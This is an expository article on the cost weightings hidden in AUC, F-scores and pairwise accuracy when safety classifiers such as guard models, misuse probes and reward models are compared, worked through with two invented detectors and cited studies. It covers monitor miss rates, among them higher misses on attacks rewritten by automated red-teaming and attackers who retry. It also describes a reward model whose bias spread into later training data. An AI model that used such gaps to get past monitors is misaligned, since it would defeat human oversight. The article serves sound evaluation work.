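# Hidden cost weightings in AUC, F-scores and pairwise accuracy when they are used to judge safety classifiers

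## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for harm or preference to inform a decision, such as whether to block a request, review an account or train on one answer rather than another. Developers and researchers compare these classifiers on benchmarks, which are collections of labelled examples, and usually rank them by a single number. That number is commonly AUC, an F-score, average precision or, for models that score preference, pairwise accuracy.

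A safety classifier can make two kinds of error. A miss (false negative) is a harmful item that it does not flag, and a false alarm (false positive) is a harmless item that it does flag. Most classifiers can reduce one only by increasing the other, so any single score that covers both must set an exchange rate between them, such as how many false alarms count as much as one miss. Anyone who ranks classifiers by that score accepts the rate, usually without having seen it. Calculating the rate requires a few definitions and one formula for expected cost.

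### Three kinds of classifier and what their scores decide

A refusal filter, or guard model, blocks requests or answers that it scores as harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into prompt moderation (is the user's request unsafe?) and response moderation (is the answer unsafe, given the request?). Instead of refusing a blocked request, a system can pass it to a less capable model, as happens when the biology classifier on Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5 fires (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. An update in August 2026 cut biology fallbacks to the less capable model by about 85% in Anthropic's testing.

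Misuse detectors flag traffic that suggests dangerous use, and a flag can affect a whole account, not only one request. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose suspicious activity passes certain thresholds can temporarily lose access to a model while the company reviews the traffic. If the customer has not given each end user an identifier, the whole organisation may lose access. OpenAI concedes that legitimate security research may occasionally trigger the system, and a false alarm that suspends access does more harm than one that leaves a single question unanswered. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a different design from Google DeepMind, which uses probes, small classifiers that take the Gemini model's internal activations as input while it processes a prompt and trigger a countermeasure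 if the score passes a threshold.

Reward models score a language model's answers. Developers use the scores as a training target, to pick the best of several answers, or to filter data (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*). The training data are typically pairs of answers to the same prompt, one "chosen" and one "rejected". The Bradley-Terry model, the usual one for such data, gives the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 as e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are their scores. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to both doesn't change it. The decision is a comparison between two answers, so it doesn't require a threshold.

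### From a score to an error rate

For the other two kinds, the classifier flags every item that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company set its cybersecurity classifiers to flag some requests it knew were likely benign, and that it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch so that fewer harmful requests would get through.

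Some classifiers leave little room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a guard model that reasons before giving a verdict produced scores of zero or one 99.8% of the time. When false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless items, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

Recall, also called the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags. The classifier's operating point is the pair (FPR, TPR) at the threshold in use. Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

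TPR is calculated only from harmful items and FPR only from harmless ones, so neither changes merely because harmful items become rarer, but precision falls. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing, and runs a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% FPR. The classifier sends an analyst 450 of the 500 phishing emails and roughly 500 legitimate ones, so a little under half of what the analyst reads is phishing. On a test set that was half phishing, the same classifier at the same threshold would have a precision of almost 99%. If the FPR in use turned out to be 1.5%, the analyst would receive about 750 legitimate emails a day, though the difference would be hard to notice on the balanced test set.

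Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can be misleading when positives are rare. Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* notes that in a population with 999 negatives for every positive, a rule that always answers "negative" is 99.9% accurate. A misuse detector that followed this rule would miss every case of misuse.

### The ROC curve, and Detectors A and B

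The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from its highest value to its lowest. It starts at (0,0), where the classifier flags nothing, and ends at (1,1), where it flags everything. A perfect classifier would reach (0,1), and random guessing gives the diagonal.

Two invented misuse detectors make the rest concrete. Their ROC curves consist of straight lines between these points:

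| FPR | TPR of Detector A | TPR of Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The benchmark on which someone must compare them is half harmful. In deployment, 1 request in 1,000 is harmful.

The two curves cross at an FPR of about 0.13, where both detectors catch roughly 77% of harmful requests. Below that FPR, A catches more of them, and above it B does. Provost and Fawcett observe that the graph alone can show which classifier is better only when one curve lies above the other throughout, so it cannot do so here.

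The graph can still rule out some operating points. The ROC convex hull is the lowest concave curve from (0,0) to (1,1) that lies on or above all the available points. A point has the lowest expected cost for some combination of costs and prevalence if and only if it lies on the hull. Each detector's curve is concave, so it is its own hull. For a user who has both detectors, the joint hull runs through A's point at 1% FPR and B's point at 20% FPR. A's point at 20% and B's at 1% fall below it, so neither could be the best choice under any view of the harms.

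### Expected cost

To choose between points that are on the hull, one has to put a price on the errors. Suppose that every miss costs the same, every false alarm costs the same, and correct decisions cost nothing. An item is harmful with a probability equal to the prevalence, and the classifier then misses it with probability 1 − TPR. Otherwise the item is harmless, and the classifier flags it with probability FPR. The expected cost per item is therefore

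prevalence × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × FPR × cost of a false alarm.

Dividing the whole expression by the cost of a false alarm changes the unit and leaves every ranking of classifiers as it was. What remains is

prevalence × (1 − TPR) × r + (1 − prevalence) × FPR,

where r is the cost ratio, the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. At a given prevalence, then, only r affects which classifier comes out cheaper. Nobody has to say what a miss costs in money or in lives, only how many false alarms it is worth. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, made the point for decisions in general: a table of costs for two classes and two decisions has "essentially only one degree of freedom".

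Take Detector A at its 1% FPR point, in deployment, with a miss counted as 100 times worse than a false alarm:

0.001 × 0.30 × 100 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.03000 + 0.00999 ≈ 0.040.

The average loss per request is 0.040 false-alarm units. A million requests produce 300 misses, which count as 30,000 units, and 9,990 false alarms, which count as one unit each. Precision at this operating point is about 6.5%, but it would be 98.6% on the benchmark, where half the requests are harmful.

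The figure of 0.040 is easier to interpret when compared with the cost of having no detector. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, suggests dividing the expected cost by the cost of flagging nothing or of flagging everything, whichever is lower. Here, flagging nothing would cost 0.001 × 100 = 0.100 per request and flagging everything would cost 0.999, so the cost of using Detector A at this operating point is 40% of the cost of flagging nothing. A ratio above 1 would mean that the user was better off without the classifier.

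Prevalence and the cost ratio affect the ranking only as a product. Ferrer combines them into one number, which in the present notation is r × prevalence / (1 − prevalence), the weight on the miss rate relative to the weight on the FPR. With r at 100, this weight is 100 on the benchmark and about 0.1 in deployment. Even a user who thinks a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm should therefore care ten times as much about a percentage point of FPR as about a percentage point of recall in deployment, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Ferrer accounts for this without resampling the benchmark, by measuring TPR and FPR on it as it stands and putting the deployment prevalence into the formula. This works as long as the two rates carry over to real traffic.

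Kramár and colleagues set such weights openly. They chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms over ordinary benign prompts, 5 on misses, and 2 on false alarms over "hard negatives", benign security questions that look like attacks. They chose these weights because real attacks are very rare and they wanted almost never to flag ordinary users. Because the weights apply to error rates, a single missed attack can still count for much more than a single false alarm when attacks are rare, even though the weight on misses is ten times smaller. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, weights of 50 and 5 would treat one missed attack as about as bad as 100 false alarms on ordinary prompts.

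On the ROC graph, points of equal expected cost lie on a straight line with slope (1 − prevalence) / (prevalence × r). Provost and Fawcett give two cases with five negatives to every positive. The slope is 5 when the two errors cost the same, and 1/5 when a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm. In the second case, the user should accept many more false alarms for each extra catch. In the deployment example with r = 100, the slope is just under 10. Detector A's curve has a slope of 70 up to 1% FPR and about 0.5 beyond it, so its expected cost is lowest at 1% FPR. Moving to 20% FPR would raise the cost from 0.040 to 0.220.

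### The best threshold for calibrated scores

One more property of a score makes the choice of threshold simple. A classifier is calibrated if its scores are probabilities that hold up: among the items it scores at 0.3, 30% are harmful. For an item with probability p of being harmful, flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and letting it pass costs p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when p exceeds

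c = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 1 / (1 + r).

This c is the cost share, and for a calibrated model it is also the optimal threshold. Elkan derived the rule for general cost tables, and *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states it as a theorem. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If missing a harmful request costs 100 times as much as flagging a harmless one (r = 100), the threshold is 1/101, just under 0.01, and the right policy flags some requests that are almost certainly harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank, which can be right to refuse a large card transaction even though it is most likely legitimate.

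The rule omits prevalence because a calibrated probability already includes it, which makes the rule easy to misapply when prevalence changes. Suppose a detector's scores are calibrated on a benchmark where half the requests are harmful, but in deployment only one request in 1,000 is. The scores will then greatly overstate the probability of harm in deployment. If harmful and harmless requests each look the same in both places and only their proportions differ, the scores can be corrected by dividing their odds by 999. A benchmark score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, then corresponds to a true probability of about 0.09. For r = 100, the rule's threshold of about 0.01 on the corrected probability is equivalent to about 0.91 on the uncorrected scores. Applying the 0.01 threshold directly to the uncorrected scores would flag a large amount of harmless traffic.

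Good ranking does not guarantee calibration either. Lek and colleagues measured expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy within each bin. Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe text above safe text better than any other guard they compared, but its calibration error was 0.1384, against 0.0875 for their own model, LLaDA-Guard. Users of scores like these have to recalibrate them or use labelled data to find the threshold with the lowest weighted error, as Kramár and colleagues did.

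### The metrics

AUC is the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn harmful item scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) state this in more general terms in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and other F-scores shift the balance between the two with a parameter β. Average precision is the mean of the precision values along the ranking, each weighted by the gain in recall at that point, and it estimates the area under the precision-recall curve. Pairwise accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one.

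Random guessing gets 50% on pairwise accuracy. In most of their benchmark, Malik and colleagues compare one chosen answer with three rejected ones, so random guessing gets only 25%. Their accuracy is therefore a different and harder measure than pairwise accuracy.

AUC, average precision and pairwise accuracy are threshold-free, meaning the evaluator can compute them without fixing a threshold in advance. An F-score needs a threshold because precision and recall are calculated from the classifier's decisions. It counts as threshold-free only if the evaluator tries every threshold and reports the best value.

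Which model ranks first can depend on whether the metric uses a fixed threshold. Lek and colleagues report both the area under the precision-recall curve and F1 at a threshold of 0.5, each multiplied by 100. Averaged over six benchmarks, the largest Qwen3Guard model leads LLaDA-Guard on area, 94.06 to 92.66, but LLaDA-Guard leads on F1, 84.91 to 82.75. On ToxicChat, one of the six, Qwen3Guard leads by five points on area and LLaDA-Guard by almost nine on F1. Lek and colleagues chose 0.5 as a standard value because the share of harmful items in real use is often unknown. For calibrated scores, though, 0.5 is the best threshold only if a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm.

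## Estimating what a miss and a false alarm cost in deployment

A miss and a false alarm rarely cost the same in deployment. Benchmarks can't supply the cost ratio r because their labels record whether a request is harmful, not what happens after a flag. Someone who knows the deployment has to estimate r. One workable approach is to name the action that follows a flag, list who is affected by each error, estimate how common harmful requests are in real traffic, and then decide how many false alarms would be acceptable to stop one more harmful request.

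### What a flag triggers

One classifier can have several cost ratios, depending on what its flags trigger. A flag that only adds a line to a log barely affects an innocent user, while one that suspends an account may lose them a week's work. *NEXUS* (2026), which concerns a system that checks AI agents' plans before they run, assigns a cost of 0 to allowing a plan, 0.1 to sending it back for revision, 0.3 to asking for confirmation and 1 to blocking it. A needless revision therefore costs a tenth as much as a needless block, so if either action would have stopped the harm, r is ten times higher for revision than for blocking.

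When a request to Claude Fable 5 is flagged, it goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model. An innocent user therefore loses only the difference between the two models' answers, which may be nothing for an easy question. Anthropic defends the very broad biology classifier it launched with by saying that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone until the classifiers improved. That comparison is relevant to whether to launch, but it doesn't help anyone set the threshold afterwards, when each false alarm denies a user an answer that Fable 5 could have given.

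The cost of a miss also depends on the action, because it includes only the harm the action would have prevented. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of a filter that screens prompts before a language model answers them, notes that the threshold with the best F1 may not give the fewest harmful answers at an acceptable refusal rate. A harmful prompt that gets past the filter does no damage if the model then refuses it, but F1 still counts it as a miss.

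*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains that in medicine, too, the risk at which treatment is worthwhile depends on how well the treatment works. Suppose a drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks but gives 1% of patients an equally harmful side effect. It is worth taking if a patient's risk of heart attack is above 10%. If the drug prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the threshold would drop to 5%. Similarly, a miss does little additional harm when users can easily get around a block, because flagging the request would not have achieved much.

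### Who bears each error

A refusal filter's false alarms fall on legitimate users. The cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added when it redeployed Fable 5 flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so that burden falls on programmers. The people a missed attack would hurt are mostly not customers, and they have no reason to complain to the team that sets the threshold. A company that estimates r from user feedback will therefore tend to set it too low.

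A misuse detection system's misses may be rare and severe, and they can happen even when the classifier flags the right account. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and after a human review the company banned it without telling the police. Eight months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), Canadian police alleged that the account's owner had killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not seen the credible and imminent planning then required for a referral to the police.

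If there was a miss, it was in the threshold for calling the police, not the one for banning. O'Leary does not claim that a referral would have prevented the attack. OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible and would refer the same account today. It now accepts more needless referrals, each of which exposes someone's private conversations to the police, in exchange for fewer misses. Bans and referrals need separate values of r.

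A reward model's errors affect users indirectly, by changing what the next model learns. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. That personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, but the habit spread to answers without it, and many examples turned up in the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5. Scattered mistakes in a reward model may partly cancel out in training, but the next model learns mistakes that consistently favor the same kind of answer. This makes it hard to assign a fixed weight to one wrong comparison.

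### How common harmful requests are

Benchmarks are a poor guide to how common unsafe prompts are in deployment, even when they start from real conversations. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, began with 21,012 distinct prompts sent to a Taiwanese chat assistant. Automated screening picked out 930 for human annotators, who labelled 48 as unsafe. At least 0.23% of the prompts were therefore unsafe, and the share could be higher because the annotators did not read the prompts that screening had excluded. Chu and colleagues then added forum posts and machine-written unsafe prompts. In the final dataset, 7.18% of prompts are unsafe, about 31 times the share found in the chat prompts.

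Labeling a random sample of traffic, flagged or not, is safer but expensive when harms are rare. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten harmful ones, and a count of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. If only 1 in 100,000 is harmful, the sample will most likely contain none.

The flag rate gives only an upper limit on how many sessions were flagged correctly or by mistake. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Those sessions could be harmful ones that the safeguards caught or harmless ones that they interrupted, and the figure alone does not show how many were of each kind.

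### A range for the cost ratio

Vickers and colleagues describe how to find out how much worse a doctor considers a missed cancer than a needless biopsy, even if the doctor has never thought in ratios. The doctor first considers patients with a 2% or 98% risk of a dangerous cancer, for whom the decision is obvious, then considers risks closer to the middle until the decision is no longer clear. A doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one such cancer accepts nine needless ones, and so treats a missed cancer as 9 times worse than a needless biopsy. The equivalent question for a refusal filter is how many legitimate users one would turn away to stop one more harmful request.

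The estimate of r is usually best given as a range, because a single value would hide disagreement about it. A team may quickly agree that preventing one miss is worth 50 refusals but not 5,000, and never agree about 400. Researchers have often asked the public a similar question about cancer screening, and the answers vary widely. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* reports a choice experiment in which participants would accept 205 extra false positives to save one life. It also cites an estimate of about 48 for breast cancer, and a survey in which 63% of women thought 500 or more reasonable and 37% would tolerate 10,000. Differences in method must explain part of that spread, but the women in the last survey answered the same question and still disagreed by a factor of at least 20.

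An interval is often enough to settle the choice. For Detectors A and B, moving from A's point at 1% FPR to B's at 20% catches 260 more harmful requests per million when 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. It also adds about 189,800 false alarms, or 730 for each extra catch. B's point is therefore the cheaper of the two only if r exceeds 730. The same arithmetic gives the other boundaries:

| r if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful | r if 1 in 100,000 is harmful | Cheapest choice |
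|---|---|---|
| below 14 | below 1,400 | Flag nothing |
| 14 to 730 | 1,400 to 73,000 | Detector A at 1% FPR |
| 730 to 20,000 | 73,000 to 2 million | Detector B at 20% FPR |
| above 20,000 | above 2 million | Flag everything |

At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a team whose range for r is 50 to 500 can choose A without estimating r more precisely. A team whose range is 50 to 5,000 only needs to decide whether r is above or below 730, which is easier than estimating r itself. Prevalence matters just as much, because if the estimate of it is wrong by a factor of 100, every boundary moves by the same factor.

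*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) applies this reasoning in dollars to a monitor for customer-service drafts. It assigns $50 to each error that reaches a customer and $0.42 to each correct draft that a senior agent reviews needlessly, so r is 119. If 2% of drafts contain errors, having no monitor costs $1,000 per 1,000 queries, while the best setting costs $8.96. The paper acknowledges that these amounts may not transfer to any real deployment. The conclusion that the monitor pays for itself is more reliable, because it holds for every reasonable estimate of what an error costs.

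### The weighted error in the Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues reported their weights, so a cost ratio can be worked out from them. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to misses and 2 to false alarms on hard negatives (benign security questions). They used the weighted average of the error rates both to set each probe's threshold on validation data and to compare the finished classifiers on test data. The validation data contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so the weight of 2 affected the comparison but not the thresholds.

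The weights multiply rates, and r compares single events. To convert one into the other, set the weighted error beside the expected cost. With one kind of harmless request, and FNR (the false-negative rate) standing for 1 − TPR, the two are

weight on FNR × FNR + weight on FPR × FPR

and

prevalence × r × FNR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR.

They rank all classifiers alike when the two coefficients stand in the same ratio in both lines, which gives

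r = (weight on FNR / weight on FPR) × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence.

For weights of 5 and 50, the first factor is 0.1. If 1 request in 1,000 is an attack, r is 0.1 × 999, or about 100. If 1 request in 100,000 is an attack, r is about 10,000. Another company that copied the weights into a service where 1 request in 100 is harmful would treat a miss as only about 10 times as bad as a false alarm.

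Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the lower weight produced few false alarms but extremely high miss rates. With the higher weight, the probe they selected for further experiments missed 42% of the attacks that an automated red-teaming system had rewritten, down from 70%. The false alarm rate on ordinary short prompts rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. At 1 attack in 1,000, the change raised r from 20 to 100.

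It also reordered the classifiers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier with a written prompt, has the lowest test error when misses carry a weight of 5 and comes eighth when they carry a weight of 1. Its own error rates are the same in both comparisons, because it returns a verdict directly and has no threshold to adjust. At the higher weight its test error of 2.04% comes from average rates of about 0.5% on ordinary prompts, 16.9% on hard negatives and 11.5% on attacks:

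(50 × 0.5 + 2 × 16.9 + 5 × 11.5) / 57 ≈ 2.04.

About half of the total comes from misses, even though their weight is a tenth of the largest one.

The weight on hard negatives can have the opposite of its intended effect. Kramár and colleagues made it small because they considered an occasional false alarm on a security question acceptable. But the weight applies to a false-alarm rate, and a rate over a small group covers few events, so each event carries more of the weight. If benign security questions make up 1% of harmless traffic, a false alarm on one of them has a weight of 2/0.01 = 200, about four times the weight of a false alarm on an ordinary prompt, which is 50/0.99, or about 51. False alarms on security questions count less than others, as intended, only if such questions exceed about 4% of harmless traffic.

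Early in their project, Kramár and colleagues designed probes with an automated search that minimised the largest of several weighted error rates rather than their average. No cost ratio corresponds to that rule, because lowering any error rate other than the largest leaves the maximum unchanged, while a user with a fixed cost ratio r gains from every miss or false alarm avoided.

### What a single ratio leaves out

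Some misses are more severe than others. An average r handles this well enough if the classifier misses mild and severe requests equally often. Suppose that missing a harmful request does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms for 1% of such requests, and as much as 10 false alarms for the rest. A detector that misses a tenth of each kind does harm equal to about 2 false alarms per harmful request. If it still misses a tenth overall but misses every severe request, the figure rises to 10.9. This is a realistic risk, because the probe that missed 42% of rewritten attacks missed only 9% of plain short ones, and people who disguise their requests may well be more dangerous. Reporting a separate miss rate for each kind of harm, each with its own r, would reveal the difference.

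When the number of human reviews is fixed, the choice between detectors doesn't depend on the cost ratio r. Detector A at 1% FPR flags 10,690 requests per million in deployment. If reviewers can read only 2,000, they will take the highest-scoring ones, which include about 131 harmful requests with A and about 77 with B. Reviewers read the same number of requests either way, so each extra harmful request A finds replaces a false alarm, which makes A better at any r. Flores and colleagues treat such quotas as a distinct kind of decision for this reason. The cost ratio still matters for deciding how many reviewers to hire.

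Users can also try again. If each attempt gets through independently with probability s, the chance that at least one of T attempts does is 1 − (1 − s)^T. Detector A misses 30% of harmful requests at 1% FPR, so someone with five attempts succeeds 83% of the time, compared with 18% against Detector B, which misses 4% at 20% FPR. Independence is a plausible assumption here, since Kramár and colleagues found that an attacker model that learned from its failures did no better than one that repeated its first step. Suspending the account after a flag prevents further attempts, provided the user cannot return. OpenAI had a system for spotting returning offenders, but it did not discover the Tumbler Ridge suspect's second account until after police had released the suspect's name.

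Extreme harms are the hardest to put a value on, and one person's estimate can be a thousand times another's. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) describes a miss as a critical failure and a false alarm as a loss of utility. Instead of assigning a value to each, it sets a budget for the false omission rate, the share of the items let through that are harmful. A budget avoids an argument about the value of lives, but it still implies a relative weight for misses and false alarms. With 1 harmful request in 1,000, having no detector gives a false omission rate of 0.1%, and Detector A at 1% FPR lowers it to 0.03%. A budget of 0.01% would rule out A and force the user to run B at an FPR of about 19%. Whoever sets that budget should know that, compared with A at 1% FPR, it produces about 800 more false alarms for each additional harmful request caught.

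Even when people agree how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, acting on that ratio may require more evidence than anyone can gather. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies such a ratio to the decision to release a model, where a false alarm is a needless delay. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that the model is unsafe and counts an unsafe release as 100 times worse than a delay. The regulator would need a clean result on at least 915 tests at a harm rate of 1 in 100, and on at least 92,097 at 1 in 10,000.

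### The case for leaving costs unstated

Most published evaluations include no costs for misses or false alarms. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, and AUC was the most common at the third, a health conference.

There are good reasons for this. A cost ratio is a value judgement on which users differ, and a developer could choose weights that favour its own model. Results with different weights are also hard to compare. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash made the same errors in both of Kramár and colleagues' comparisons, but its test error was 2.04% in one and 1.32% in the other because the weights differed.

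A metric weights misses against false alarms even when it doesn't state the weights. Accuracy counts both errors equally, which in criminal sentencing, as Flores and colleagues point out, equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. Under AUC, they argue, the relative importance of the two errors depends on the scores of the model being evaluated. Neither weighting is more objective than one a hospital or company would choose for itself, and both are harder to dispute because nobody has written them down. Someone must eventually decide how to weight the errors because, as Vickers and colleagues observe, a prediction cannot guide a decision if nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low.

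A paper can state its cost weights and still report comparable results. Kramár and colleagues print the error rate on each dataset beside the weighted total, so anyone who rejects their weights can substitute others. But the probes' error rates come from thresholds that suit weights of 50 and 5, so a team with a very different r would also need the rates at other thresholds.

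## The cost weights inside AUC

Much of AUC's appeal is that evaluators don't have to state any costs, so two evaluators who run the same classifier on the same items get the same number. Detector A has an AUC of 0.866 and Detector B has 0.915, so a benchmark that ranks by AUC puts B first. But when 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, A at 1% FPR has the lowest cost for every cost ratio from 14 to 730. At a cost ratio of 100, A's cost is 0.040 per request, while B's lowest possible cost is 0.070.

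Splitting the area by FPR shows where B's lead comes from.

| FPR range | Area under A's curve | Area under B's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.0035 | 0.0020 |
| 0.01 to 0.20 | 0.1425 | 0.1292 |
| 0.20 to 1 | 0.7200 | 0.7840 |
| Total | 0.8660 | 0.9152 |

A is ahead in the first two rows. B's whole lead comes from the third, where the detector flags more than a fifth of all harmless requests. AUC averages TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1, weighting them equally, so the third row gets 80% of the weight.

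Crossing curves like these are common. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, notes that developers mostly compare similar classifiers, whose curves usually cross, and cites a comparison on ten datasets in which only one dataset had a classifier that dominated the rest. His main objection to AUC, however, is to the costs it implies.

### From expected cost to AUC

Hand showed that AUC is an average of misclassification costs and derived the weights. The derivation is shortest for calibrated scores, which Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) use in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*.

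Start with a single cost ratio, and measure cost on a scale where one miss and one false alarm together cost 1. A false alarm then costs c, the cost share, and a miss costs 1 − c. For calibrated scores the best threshold is c itself. With π for prevalence, and TPR(c) and FPR(c) for the rates at that threshold, the minimum loss per item is

L(c) = π × (1 − c) × (1 − TPR(c)) + (1 − π) × c × FPR(c).

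An evaluator who doesn't know c can average L(c) over the values it might take, with a weight w(c) on each:

average loss = ∫ L(c) w(c) dc.

So far the method is reasonable, because the evaluator chooses w from what is known about the deployment and applies it to every classifier. Hand asked what happens if w is instead the distribution of the classifier's own scores. If 5% of all items score between 0.30 and 0.31, for example, cost shares between 0.30 and 0.31 get 5% of the weight. Let f(c) be the density of scores over all items, h(c) the density among harmful items and g(c) the density among harmless ones. Calibration means that a share c of the items with score c are harmful, so

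c × f(c) = π × h(c), and (1 − c) × f(c) = (1 − π) × g(c).

Putting f in place of w and substituting these two equations gives

average loss = π × (1 − π) × ∫ [ g(c) × (1 − TPR(c)) + h(c) × FPR(c) ] dc.

Both terms in the integral describe the same event. The first takes a random harmless item with score c and multiplies by the share of harmful items that score below it. The second takes a random harmful item and multiplies by the share of harmless items that score above it. Each therefore integrates to the probability that a random harmful item scores lower than a random harmless one, which is 1 − AUC. The result is

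average minimum loss = 2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − AUC).

Prevalence is the same for every classifier on a benchmark, so ranking by AUC and ranking by this average loss give the same order.

The result holds even if the classifier's scores are not calibrated, because Hand's original derivation pairs each threshold with the cost ratio for which it is the best choice, whatever the scale of the scores. The result does require a concave ROC curve. If the curve has a dent, the thresholds inside the dent are never optimal, and the average loss corresponds to the area under the convex hull instead. In one of Hand's examples, the AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing, while the area under the hull is 0.75.

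The problem is that w depends on the classifier. Two classifiers produce different scores, so f differs between them, and AUC averages their losses using different weights on the cost ratios. Hand gives the example of two concave curves that both have an AUC of 0.75. For one, about 0.7 of the weight falls on the case where the two errors have equal costs, and for the other, that case has no weight. But how bad a missed attack is relative to a needless block depends on the attack and the block, not on which vendor's classifier made the mistake. Hand compares the practice to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres and calling the one with the larger number taller. Hilden made a closely related criticism in 1991, as Hand and Anagnostopoulos acknowledge.

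### The implied weights of Detectors A and B

For an ROC curve made of straight lines, Hand's weights reduce to arithmetic. Each segment of the hull corresponds to one cost ratio, the one at which a user would be indifferent between its two ends. Moving along the segment adds ΔFPR to the false-positive rate and ΔTPR to the true-positive rate, and the extra false alarms exactly offset the extra catches when

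r = (ΔFPR / ΔTPR) × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence.

The weight on that ratio is the share of all items whose scores lie in the segment:

weight = prevalence × ΔTPR + (1 − prevalence) × ΔFPR.

Detector A's first segment runs from (0, 0) to (0.01, 0.70). On the benchmark, its cost ratio is 0.01 / 0.70 = 1/70 and its weight is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.355. The same calculation applies to the other segments.

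| Detector and FPR range | Implied r on the benchmark | Weight | Implied r at 1 in 1,000 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0 to 0.01 | 1/70 | 0.355 | 14 | 0.011 |
| A, 0.01 to 0.20 | 1.9 | 0.145 | 1,900 | 0.190 |
| A, 0.20 to 1 | 4 | 0.500 | 4,000 | 0.799 |
| B, 0 to 0.01 | 1/40 | 0.205 | 25 | 0.010 |
| B, 0.01 to 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.375 | 340 | 0.190 |
| B, 0.20 to 1 | 20 | 0.420 | 20,000 | 0.799 |

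These weights reproduce the AUC. Detector A's minimum losses on the benchmark are 0.007 at r = 1/70, 0.1 at r = 1.9 and 0.1 at r = 4. Their weighted average is 0.067, which equals 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.866). The same calculation for B gives 0.042.

On the benchmark, over a third of A's weight falls on a ratio at which one false alarm is as bad as 70 misses. Hardly anyone who runs a misuse detector weighs the two errors that way. B has 42% of its weight at r = 20, where A has none.

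The mismatch matters for the ranking. Anyone can evaluate both detectors at A's three cost ratios with A's weights, or both at B's ratios with B's weights, choosing the best threshold each time:

| Weights applied to both detectors | Average loss of A | Average loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| A's | 0.067 | 0.027 |
| B's | 0.027 | 0.042 |

Each classifier has the lower loss under the other's weights. (The two values of 0.027 are equal because swapping the weights of two concave curves always gives the same loss.) AUC ranks B ahead because it compares A's loss under A's weights (0.067, first row) with B's loss under B's weights (0.042, second row). This comparison doesn't apply the same weights to both classifiers, and the order reverses when both are judged with B's weights.

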